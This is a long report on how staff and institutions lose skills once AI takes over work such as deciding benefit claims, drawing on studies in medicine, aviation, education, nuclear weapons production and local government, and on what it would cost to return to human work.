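An office that can rebuild its old claims software still needs people who can decide claims with it. A caseworker who decided claims for ten years may lose the skill after AI takes over, which is called deskilling. Someone hired after that may never learn it. A caseworker who checks the AI's rulings may stop noticing its mistakes.

These losses complicate a return to human work in different ways. A rusty caseworker may need only a few weeks of practice, whereas a new one needs full training from somebody who still knows the job. An inattentive checker may still be able to decide claims but miss the system's errors, so the office may not learn that it should turn the system off.

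### Doctors, pilots and lawyers

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera while AI marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI, and looked only at colonoscopies done without it. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more colonoscopies.

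The comparison wasn't randomised, so something other than AI may have changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, mentions the season and the mix of patients as possible explanations, and found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts further objections that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. Doctors who had lost skill should have done worse on those measures too, but advanced growths are rarer, so a study of this size could easily miss a modest decline in their detection.

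*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% and then to 36.3%. Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before.

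The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. After adjustment for other factors, the Polish doctors' odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%, with a plausible range of 11% to 47%. The experienced Norwegians' odds of finding a polyp fell by 7%, with a plausible range from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. Although one study measured adenomas and the other polyps, a fall in the odds of 11% to 24% would fit both.

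The timing differed too. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when Budzyń's team measured their unaided work. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling might wear off once the AI is gone, which would help an office that wants to go back. But AI hadn't improved the experienced NorwegNorwegian doctors' results, and if they mostly ignored it, they had little opportunity to lose skill. The less experienced doctors were also about 17 months further into the study by the final phase, and what they learned in that time could hide a loss of skill.

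Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the automation they could use. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation flew seemed to do worse at these tasks. This is worrying for a benefits office, because deciding claims consists almost entirely of this kind of mental work.

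Some professionals get better at unaided work after using AI. A trial by the economist David Autor and others gave some of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms an AI drafting tool for three months. When all of them then worked without it, the lawyers who had used AI scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on average than those who hadn't, according to the newsletter The Signal. Senior lawyers gained the most, at 0.45 standard deviations. Junior lawyers who had used AI produced more good results but also more poor ones. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes training in how best to use the tool, so a firm that only hands out licences may not get the same result.

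### People who never learn the task

The lawyers' results suggest that AI is riskier for people who are still learning. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this on nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutor version that gave hints, or with no AI. Practice grades improved by 48% with the chatbot and by 127% with the tutor. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot got grades 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The tutor version largely avoided this harm.

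Experienced workers can also fail to learn something new when they use AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised study from Anthropic's fellows programme in which 52 programmers worked on two tasks with a code library none of them had used. More than half had at least seven years' experience. Half of the programmers had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, which everyone took without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

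Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. The four who only had it write the code averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. Two people who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may already have been better programmers.

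Larger trials in 2026 produced mixed results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people an AI assistant for a dozen fraction problems, then removed it without warning. This group got 57% of the last three problems right, against 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. But the screening may have left more people with weak arithmetic in the AI group. The researchers fixed the screening in a second experiment with 585 people, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%). The AI group also skipped more of the final problems, but in the second experiment that difference was small enough to be chance.

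Fifteen minutes is too short a time for people to forget how to do fractions. The group without AI had just worked through a dozen problems themselves, so they had probably warmed up in a way the AI group hadn't. Within the AI group, people who mostly asked for answers later got 65% right, while those who asked for hints got 76%, almost the same as the group without AI.

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite overall effect in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher on another a week later. Students who had AI write for them submitted better essays at first, but a week later their unaided essays were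 no better than those of students who had never had access to AI.

Other trials found little effect either way. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Fan and colleagues (2025) in which 117 people wrote essays, some of them with ChatGPT. ChatGPT improved the essays but made no detectable difference to what the writers learned. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI helped people while they had it but gave them no reliable advantage in later rounds, and the people who did best with AI tended to do worse without it. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

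Most of these experiments lasted less than a day. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary school students for up to 30 months as they took up AI at different times. After six months with AI, students' homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Scores in the high school and college entrance exams fell by about as much, but the full loss took two years to appear. If skills at work erode in the same way, a benefits office that tested its staff six months after adopting AI could get a falsely reassuring result.

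The Chinese students chose when to start using AI and reported the timing themselves. Some might have turned to AI because their motivation was already slipping. Losses were about 5% for students who used AI for up to an hour a week and 30% for those who used it for five hours or more, according to The Decoder's *A 26000 student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*. This pattern is consistent with AI harming learning, but it would also appear if struggling students used AI most. The estimated loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025, so students or their teachers may have been adapting.

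Time may explain the difference between these results. The American undergraduates spent as long on the task with AI as without it, and spent more of that time reading. Most of the Chinese students used AI to finish sooner, but those who spent as long on their homework as students without AI had similar exam scores. Students seem to learn less when they use AI to skip the work, and an office with a backlog usually buys AI so that its staff can skip some of theirs. A new caseworker might learn a great deal by discussing each claim with an AI system, but not if the manager expects 40 claims a day.

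### Checking without noticing

A person can keep a skill and still fail to use it when AI offers an answer. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 45%.

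People who learned a skill with AI may also be worse at checking AI's work. In Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the gap between programmers who had used AI and those who had not was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. A caseworker who has never written a bad ruling and had a supervisor send it back may find it harder to recognise a bad ruling written by a machine.

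Weaker checking can make an AI system look more accurate. Suppose a system drafts 1,000 rulings a month and gets 40 of them wrong. Attentive caseworkers catch 80% of the mistakes and report 32. After two years of mostly good drafts, they catch only 40% and report 16. The office's records now show half as many errors, although the system hasn't improved and 24 wrong rulings a month reach claimants instead of 8. An office can detect the decline in checking by mixing rulings with known mistakes into the drafts and counting how many its staff find. Airport security services test their staff in a similar way, by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray pictures of luggage.

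Asking caseworkers whether they still have their skills is less reliable. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, people who had used AI rated their later unaided work as more successful than others rated theirs, but they did not reliably perform better. Productivity figures can also mislead. In a logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's results with AI overstated what they could then do alone. Those who had asked AI for help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked, though weaker players may have been more likely to ask.

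A test of unaided skill also needs supervision. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used data from a mathematics platform to compare questions that AI could easily answer with questions that it couldn't. After ChatGPT's release, students got worse at the questions AI could easily answer in supervised tests. In unsupervised tests they appeared to get better at them, and their odds of a correct answer rose by 85% relative to the other questions. If an office emailed its caseworkers a quiz, the scores might mainly reflect how good their AI was.

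### When the system disappears overnight

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked access there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries, using data on more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools that get around internet blocks, so some of the programmers may have recovered because they regained access to ChatGPT.

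In a later version of the research, with more than 36,000 users, the ban's effects varied with experience. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The ban is weak evidence about the effects of long-term dependence because ChatGPT had been public for only four months, which gave programmers little time to forget how to work without it.

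When short software outages cut off the AI that suggested replies to customer-support agents at one company, the agents remained more productive than they had been before it was introduced. Those who had followed its suggestions most closely kept the largest gains. The agents had apparently learned from the suggestions, which drew on the habits of the company's best agents. But an outage that everybody expects to end soon is easier to work through than the permanent withdrawal of the AI.

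In May 2021 a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment, led Ireland's health service to shut down its computer systems nationwide. Staff went back to pen and paper, and hospitals cancelled appointments, including some for radiotherapy. According to PwC's review for the health service, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), recovery took about four months, even though the attackers handed over a decryption key within a week.

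In June 2024 another ransomware attack hit Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals in south-east London. Laboratories could process only a fraction of their usual tests and passed on results by hand. According to NHS England, the two main hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures over the following months. Because hospitals couldn't match patients' blood as quickly as usual, the health service appealed for donors with type O blood, which is safe for most people. King's College Hospital later confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death during the disruption.

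In both attacks, doctors and laboratory staff still knew their jobs but had lost their records and the connections between departments, so neither attack tests the effect of deskilling. Delays still lasted months even with a paper process to fall back on, so an office whose staff are also out of practice should expect worse. But an office that plans its exit can keep its records and choose a quiet month, which no hospital under attack could do.

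### How much practice is enough

Few studies of AI and skill cover public officials, and few last more than a few months, so an office that wants to keep its caseworkers in practice has to rely on evidence from other fields. One of the clearest experiments concerns cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which hospital staff learn but seldom perform. In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, Anderson and colleagues (2019) had nurses do short practice sessions every one, three, six or twelve months. After a year, 58% of the monthly group could perform excellent CPR, compared with 26% of the three-month group, 21% of the six-month group and 15% of the twelve-month group. Most of the benefit came from increasing practice from quarterly to monthly.

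CPR is a short physical routine, so the figures don't apply directly to benefit claims. But they suggest that an annual refresher, probably the easiest kind to schedule, may achieve very little. What people practise also matters. American rules require pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days before carrying passengers. That exercises the hand-flying that Casner's pilots had mostly kept, but does much less for the navigation and diagnosis they had lost. Caseworkers would make a similar mistake if they practised filling in the old forms while AI still weighed the medical evidence.

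Staff can practise regularly without reducing output much. Suppose a caseworker can handle 40 claims a day with AI and 10 without it. Over a 20-day month, the caseworker would handle 800 claims using AI every day, or 770 if one day were spent working by hand, a loss of just under 4%. If the office picks the practice claims at random and also runs them through the AI, it can compare the two sets of decisions. This provides a monthly check on both the system and the staff, which helps justify the lost output.

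An office could also have the AI ask caseworkers for their own view before showing its answer, which would work somewhat like the Turkish students' tutor. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested a lighter remedy, giving people feedback on how they were using an AI assistant. When they later worked without the assistant, they scored close to people who had never had one. That would be enough to protect a skill, but like the tutor's hints, it depends on people spending longer on each task, and a manager with a backlog may be tempted to turn the feature off.

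To find out whether it could cope without AI, an office would have to switch the AI off for a day, because practice by individuals doesn't test the office as a whole. The drill might reveal that nobody can print the old forms, that only one supervisor knows how to rank urgent claims, or that another department's software rejects anything the AI hasn't labelled. Hospitals rehearse for computer failures for much the same reason. A day is too short to show what happens when the backlog builds up, so an office might let one team work by hand for a month instead.

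A drill would also expose a staff shortage that practice can't fix. If each caseworker handled 10 claims a day instead of 40, the office would need four times as many caseworkers to keep up.

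## How long it takes to rebuild lost staff and know-how

A benefits office that needs four times as many caseworkers can advertise the jobs tomorrow, but it will wait much longer for people who can do them, because recruits need training and some of what they need to learn isn't in any manual. Experienced caseworkers know which doctors' letters to follow up by phone, which claims can wait, and who in the payments team can release money on a Friday afternoon. An institution loses this knowledge when it stops doing the work or when the people who did it leave. Economists call this organisational forgetting.

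### How fast an institution forgets

The usual model treats experience as a stock that wears away unless new work replaces it:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here K(t) is the institution's accumulated experience in month t, q(t−1) is the amount of work it did the month before, and λ is the share of its experience that it keeps from one month to the next. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, put λ at about 0.96 for Lockheed's production of the L-1011 airliner, a loss of about 4% a month. At that rate, with no new work, 61% of the experience remains after one year (0.96¹²) and 23% after three.

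Losing experience reduces output, but less than proportionally. By an old rule of thumb in aircraft building, each doubling of experience cuts the labour needed per plane by 20%. By that rule, a factory that restarted after a year would need about 17% more labour per plane, and one that restarted after three years would need 60% more. If benefit claims followed the same pattern, a caseworker who used to decide ten claims a day would decide eight or nine after a year's break and about six after three years. A return to human work would then be slow and expensive, but still possible.

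Keeping a little of the work helps only slightly. If AI took over 90% of the claims and caseworkers kept deciding the rest by hand, the office would have 31% of its old experience after three years, compared with 23% if AI took over all of them.

Some economists think studies like Benkard's overstate forgetting. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes work by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, who examined production costs before and after strikes at Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. The three also modelled McDonnell Douglas's costs using parts shortages, strikes and airlines taking parts from unfinished planes for repairs. Those disruptions explained the rise in costs that other researchers would have attributed to forgetting.

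A strike is too short to show what happens over three years. But supervisors and managers stayed and worked on the production line during the strikes, and the economists think this is why the companies lost so little know-how. An office might likewise keep much of its know-how if the people who understand the whole process stay.

Ambulance companies lose know-how much faster than Lockheed did. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, studied ambulance trips for injured patients in Mississippi and found that companies kept about 70% of their experience from one quarter to the next, which leaves roughly 25% after a year. Because the records identified each paramedic, David and Brachet could separate losses from people leaving from losses due to lack of practice, and they found that people leaving accounted for about 62% of the total.

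In one study's estimates, a paramedic's experience kept 77% of its value each quarter if they stayed with the company and 37% if they left. After a year with no new work, 35% would remain for someone who stayed and 2% for someone who left. An office that moves its caseworkers to other jobs in the same building may therefore keep far more of their experience than one that dismisses them. The effect on performance was modest, though. Paramedics with 50% more experience finished a trip about 40 seconds sooner, so losing 75% of their experience would add a little over two minutes to a trip.

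The rate at which organizations lose know-how varies just as widely in other kinds of work. *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* followed 36 pizza stores for a year and a half and found that they lost knowledge quickly. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* found almost no loss over seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm. The most likely explanations are that pizza stores replace their staff often, while engineers stay longer and leave drawings and calculations that their successors can consult.

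Like the engineering firm, a benefits office has written rules and old case files. Standard procedures also help. Hong (2025), in *When does employee turnover matter?*, examined IT projects at 94 US federal agencies and found that turnover did less damage where tasks were standardised and the chief information officer had central authority. But benefit law changes every year. Once AI decides the claims, the office may put each change into the AI's instructions and stop updating its guidance for staff. A caseworker who came back after three years would then remember the old rules and find no manual for the new ones.

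### What rebuilding has taken

The American nuclear weapons programme had to relearn how to make a material code-named Fogbank. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee had made it in the 1980s, but the plant's production facilities closed in the 1990s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons, decided it needed more Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. By then the agency had few records of the process, and almost all the experts had retired or left, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009).

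NNSA knew this was a risk and made a sensible plan to build a new plant by March 2005, leaving two years for practice, and meanwhile test the process in a small surviving pilot plant. The new plant opened a year late. Work at the pilot plant stopped for lack of money after 2003 and resumed in 2004 on a smaller scale than planned. In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty, and an emergency effort failed to fix them in time. The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year late and eight years after the decision to restart.

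GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute material, and $24 million to keep Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, on standby. NNSA had considered a substitute in 2000 but dropped the idea, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. A review of an earlier warhead programme had already warned the agency that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often a false assumption.

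Engineers used historical records to rebuild the process for making Fogbank, according to a Los Alamos journal article quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The records didn't mention that an impurity in the old raw material was essential to the product, because the original workers hadn't known this themselves. Modern cleaning removed the impurity. Better record-keeping in the 1980s couldn't have prevented this problem, but someone still making the material might have noticed when it changed.

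In a later reply published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, NNSA acknowledged that it had lost many experienced people, but said that it had solved every production problem and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. The Center argued in a separate article that bad management caused the delay and that the delay didn't show a lack of expertise at the agency. GAO's account supports both explanations, since NNSA had lost the knowledge and also failed to carry out its plan to recover it.

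Detailed records can help a good deal when the original workers understood the process. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, documented every step before it closed. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that its production work still uses those documents.

Britain had a similar difficulty with submarines. It ordered the first of its Astute class in 1997, about 11 years after ordering the first of the previous class. In the meantime the shipyard at Barrow had shed most of its workforce. The navy expected the first boat in 2005 and commissioned it in 2010, and by 2009 the first three were more than £1 billion over budget. Schank, Lacroix and colleagues found in *Learning from Experience* that the defence ministry and its contractors had both greatly underestimated the effect of the gap. The ministry had also handed over responsibilities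 it used to carry itself, so lost skills don't account for the whole delay. To recover, the yard brought in experienced engineers from Electric Boat, an American company that had kept building submarines.

The US Navy found it much easier to bring back a skill that it had let lapse. For about a decade, it didn't teach its officers to navigate by the stars, because satellite navigation was more accurate and easier to use. Worries about jamming and cyberattacks led it to reintroduce the subject at the Naval Academy in 2015, starting with only a few hours of lessons. The method was in textbooks, and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it. A few hours of lessons don't produce expert navigators, but the Navy needed the skill only as a backup.

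Relearning how to decide benefit claims would probably take longer than relearning how to navigate by the stars, but less time than relearning how to build submarines. Staff can learn the law in a classroom, but they learn to judge conflicting medical evidence by doing it under supervision. In both the navigation and submarine cases, another institution had kept the skill and could teach it. If every benefits office in a country had automated at about the same time, there might be nobody left to teach the work.

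### Towns that took services back

These cases are famous because something went wrong or seemed quaint, so they may not be typical. American local governments provide a larger sample. Amir Hefetz and Mildred Warner used national surveys in which city and county managers report every five years who delivers each of dozens of services, such as refuse collection and road repair. Governments brought about 11% of services back in-house between 1992 and 1997, and about 18% between 1997 and 2002. In the second period, they brought back more services than they newly contracted out.

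Managers most often said they had brought a service back because its quality was poor, and next most often because contracting had saved too little money. Many governments had also kept running part of a service themselves while a contractor did the rest. A city that still collects refuse in a few districts has trucks, supervisors and an idea of what the job should cost, so it can judge the contractor's work and take over more districts if necessary.

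The surveys are good evidence that institutions do reverse decisions to outsource work. They contain little information about how long it took to bring each service back, and managers presumably tried this mainly with services they thought they could run.

Taking work back from AI is also harder in one important way, because there are no outgoing workers to hire. A city that ends a refuse contract can hire the contractor's drivers, who were doing the job the day before. For an office that drops an AI system, the nearest equivalent would be caseworkers at other offices that hadn't automated.

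### Cuts that AI causes and cuts that AI is meant to cover

An institution can cut staff because AI has made them unnecessary, or it can lose staff for budget or political reasons and then use AI to do their work. Either way it ends up with fewer people and more AI, but the order affects how safely it can back out.

If the office introduces the AI before cutting staff, it can watch the AI handle claims while the caseworkers are still there to take the claims back if it performs badly. If the office cuts staff first, the caseworkers will have gone before anyone knows whether the AI can do their work.

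Much of the recent evidence from the United States concerns staff cuts that came before AI adoption. Government Executive's *Federal workforce losses are mounting, and agencies need a plan* (2025), a commentary by a former head of human resources at the tax agency, put expected departures from the federal government at roughly 300,000. More than a third were in the Defense, Treasury and Agriculture departments.

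In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop to check or approve what AI does was "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff or contract support. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas would let AI agents run without a person only if the agency had a very good framework for managing risk, an analysis of its networks and a strong buffer zone to protect them. He also wanted agents to have minimal access, and said that the department could monitor its networks and tools continuously.

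Rojas was speaking about IT and security, and did not speak for the whole government. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued at the same event for keeping people involved. Still, continuous network monitoring won't normally show that an AI agent misread a file, though it can show that the agent opened one it shouldn't have. An agency that removes its human checkers for lack of money loses both a way to find such mistakes and the staff who could take over the task.

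State and local governments are also tempted to replace staff with technology. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, reports that Idaho's head of human resources was looking for ways to provide services with fewer people, especially in enrolling residents in state benefits, and expected technology to fill many of the jobs. When Indiana introduced online forms and a call centre in place of interviews with career caseworkers, denials of benefit applications rose by 50%. The remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many of them burned out and left. A failing system can therefore drive out the staff a state would need to replace it.

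A restructure at Britain's Department for Business and Trade has been labelled "AI-enabled". *Technology cannot replace trust* (2026), an opinion piece in Civil Service World, objects that civil service reform should be done with staff and not to them. A department might apply the label "AI-enabled" to job cuts because AI has taken over part of the work, or because it has to save money and hopes that AI will make up the difference. To tell which, one would need to know whether the department measured the AI's performance on the affected jobs before deciding how many to cut.

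Evidence that AI itself has reduced government jobs is weaker. In *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026) combined US federal employment records from 2019 to 2024 with scores for how much of each occupation's work AI could in principle do or assist. A typical quarterly shift (one standard deviation) in an agency's workforce towards high-scoring occupations was associated with a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the share of routine jobs and a rise of 1.5 points in the share of expert jobs.

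These figures don't measure the use of AI. Each occupation's score stayed fixed, so an agency's exposure could change only if its mix of jobs changed. If scientists had a higher score than clerks, an agency that hired more scientists and fewer clerks would show the same pattern even if it had never bought an AI system. Pieroni and Rossello Roig say they can't identify an effect of AI, and their data stop before the large cuts of 2025.

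### Fewer juniors now, fewer experts later

Caseworkers in a benefits office become experts partly by doing routine work. They start with simple claims, learn what ordinary evidence looks like, and move on to disputed cases after a few years. AI tends to take over the simple claims first, which leaves less for beginners to do. A manager who needs to save money can then stop recruiting without dismissing anybody.

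The damage takes years to appear. Suppose the office has 20 experts, two leave each year, and a recruit needs eight years to become an expert. If the office stops recruiting for five years, it still has 20 experts for the first eight years, because earlier recruits finish their training and replace the people who leave. The number then falls by two a year, from 20 to 10, before the next recruits are ready. If the office resumed recruiting only after it noticed the shortage, it would wait another eight years for the first new expert.

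An office can normally fill such a gap by hiring experts from elsewhere, but that works less well if other offices stopped recruiting at the same time, since they will all be short of experts in the same years. Each office also has a reason to let the others do the training, as employers did with typists.

Governments may struggle to recruit even when they want to. According to the Roosevelt Institute, the number of people applying for government jobs in the United States halved between 2021 and 2022. In November 2023 state and local governments had twice as many openings as hires, and eligibility workers, who decide who qualifies for benefits, had some of the highest vacancy rates. Recruiting could be easier now if AI has reduced demand for office workers elsewhere, but new staff would still need training.

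AI may also shorten the training. A good tutoring system could take a beginner through hundreds of past claims, with immediate feedback, in less time than those claims would take to arrive. If that cut training from eight years to four, a five-year pause in recruiting would still leave the office with half its experts at the lowest point, but the recovery would begin four years earlier. The office may also need fewer experts if AI handles hard claims reliably. Planning on that is reasonable for an office that never expects to go back to working without AI, but unwise for one that tells the public it could.

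### What a core team costs

One remedy is to retain a core team, a small group that keeps doing the work by hand. Suppose the office decides 400 claims a day, which takes 40 caseworkers by hand or ten with AI. A core team of four would decide 40 claims a day by hand, and nine colleagues using AI would decide the other 360. The office would then employ 13 people instead of ten, so the core team would use up three of the 30 salaries that AI saved, or 10% of the saving.

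Suppose that the office later has to give up AI and only the core can still decide claims by hand. Each of them can train two people at a time, and training takes six months. A newly trained caseworker needs two more years of experience before training anyone else. The size of the core then determines how long the office takes to get back to 40 trained caseworkers, if nobody leaves:

| People in the core | Share of the AI saving it uses up | Time to reach 40 caseworkers |
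|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 3½ years |
| 4 | 10% | 2½ years |
| 10 | 25% | 1 year |

Even an office with a core of ten can't switch off its AI immediately. It would have to keep the system running for a year, check it more closely, and hand claims over to people as they finished their training. An office with no core would depend on trainers from elsewhere, as the Barrow shipyard did.

Unlike occasional practice for everybody, a core team that works by hand full-time stays as experienced as before and keeps the forms, guidance and contacts with other departments in use. The office could also rotate other caseworkers through the team for a few months each, which would spread the skill and slow its loss.

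An office that lost its staff to a budget cut before it had AI would find it harder to afford a core staff. The cut already took the 30 salaries it could have drawn on, so it would have to ask for new money to pay people who work more slowly than the AI.

Even when an office has the money for a core team, the team is an easy target for budget cuts. Its members decide ten claims a day while their colleagues decide 40, so they rank last in productivity. Cutting them saves money this year, and the loss appears only if the office has to leave its AI system, perhaps under a manager who had no part in the cut.

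NNSA's choices fit this pattern. According to GAO, work at the Fogbank pilot plant stopped because the agency moved the money to programmes that then had higher priority, although the plant was its best chance to practise before full production. Yet in fiscal year 2008 it spent $24 million to keep Pantex on standby, which included maintaining the technicians' skills. Those technicians had warheads to assemble within months, while the pilot plant's work would be useful only years later. An office whose AI system is working does not expect to need its core staff by any particular date.

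The team is more likely to survive if it also does work the office needs every week. It could hear appeals, take the claims the AI can't settle, and decide a random sample by hand so that managers can see where the AI decides differently. A budget holder who wanted to cut the team would then have to find someone else to do this work. The arrangement can still fail if a manager asks the team to use AI temporarily to clear a busy month's backlog and the backlog never clears.

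## How adoption spreads between institutions, and whether abandonment does

An office that wants people to decide claims again may need to borrow trainers from offices that never automated. It may first suspect its own system when it hears that a similar one has failed elsewhere. Whether an office backs out can therefore depend on what other institutions have done. Political scientists call it policy diffusion when a policy or practice spreads because one government's choice affects the choices of others. They know a good deal about how adoption spreads, but much less about abandonment, an institution's decision to stop using something it had adopted.

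### Why one institution follows another

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tested four explanations for how policies spread: learning, competition, imitation and coercion. They looked at when the 675 largest US cities restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to cigarettes between 1975 and 2000.

A city learns from others when it adopts a policy because it worked for them. A benefits office would be learning if it bought a claims system after seeing a neighbour's backlog shrink with no rise in wrongful refusals. Learning can also spread abandonment, since the office might switch off its own system after seeing the neighbour's wrongful refusals climb. But success is hard to observe, and Shipan and Volden suggest that policymakers may take a policy to be successful if many cities adopt it and none repeal it.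 That is a fair shortcut for smoking rules, which research supports and cities rarely repealed. It would mislead an office about AI if others were keeping a failing system only because they were locked in, since from outside they would look much like satisfied users.

Competition discouraged smoking rules, because cities feared that diners would go to the next town. With AI, competition would more often encourage adoption. Suppose two neighbouring cities compete for employers, and one uses AI to issue building permits in two days instead of three weeks. The other has a reason to follow even if it doubts the quality of the decisions. Once both use AI, the first to return to human reviewers loses builders to its neighbour, so each would rather wait for the other to go first. San Antonio's mayor expressed this kind of worry when joining a forum of mayors on AI, saying that they must act boldly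 "or else get left behind", according to Smart Cities Dive. Benefits offices face less of this pressure because claimants seldom choose their office, though a ministry could create it by ranking offices on cost per claim.

A city that imitates chooses a policy because of who adopted it, with little regard for how it turned out. Shipan and Volden compare this to a child jumping off a garage roof because an older brother did. A small council might launch a chatbot because the capital has one. Imitation could also spread abandonment if a well-known institution publicly dropped its system. But institutions probably publicise launches more than withdrawals, so imitators would see more adoptions to copy than exits.

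Coercion comes from a higher level of government. When a state barred cities from making their own smoking rules, the odds that a city would adopt one fell by 94%. A ministry could similarly require every benefits office to use its claims system, and no office could then stop using it on its own. But the ministry could also order them all to stop, as the Trump administration did when it told federal agencies to stop using Claude.

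These influences overlap, and Shipan and Volden show how easily they can be mistaken for one another. When they tested imitation alone, a city was three times as likely to adopt a restriction if the nearest bigger city already had it. When they included all four mechanisms, that influence raised the odds by only about 58%, mainly because much of the apparent imitation had been learning. Imitation also faded fastest, with its estimated effect falling by almost half after two years, while the effects of learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. Cities that copy a leader therefore tend to do so quickly, possibly before anybody has results. Larger cities learned more from others and imitated less, which suggests that small benefits offices are the most likely to adopt AI without waiting for evidence.

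In *The iron cage revisited* (2000, first published in 1983), the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell argue that organisations in the same line of work grow alike because of coercion, imitation and professional norms. Norms spread as managers take the same courses, attend the same conferences and move between agencies, until they share an idea of how an office should be run. For example, the U.S. Conference of Mayors' *Mayors AI Playbook* (2026) advises cities drafting AI rules to look to other cities and coalitions for inspiration. If the profession came to regard AI as part of good management, a manager who gave it up might have to defend the decision to colleagues even when the system worked badly.

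### Measuring the influence of neighbours

The standard way to measure diffusion comes from Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*. They asked how likely a US state without a lottery was to adopt one in a given year. Their data covered 48 states from 1964, when New Hampshire started the first lottery, to 1986, by which time 27 had one. In condensed form, their equation is:

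P(adopt) = Φ(a + bX + cN)

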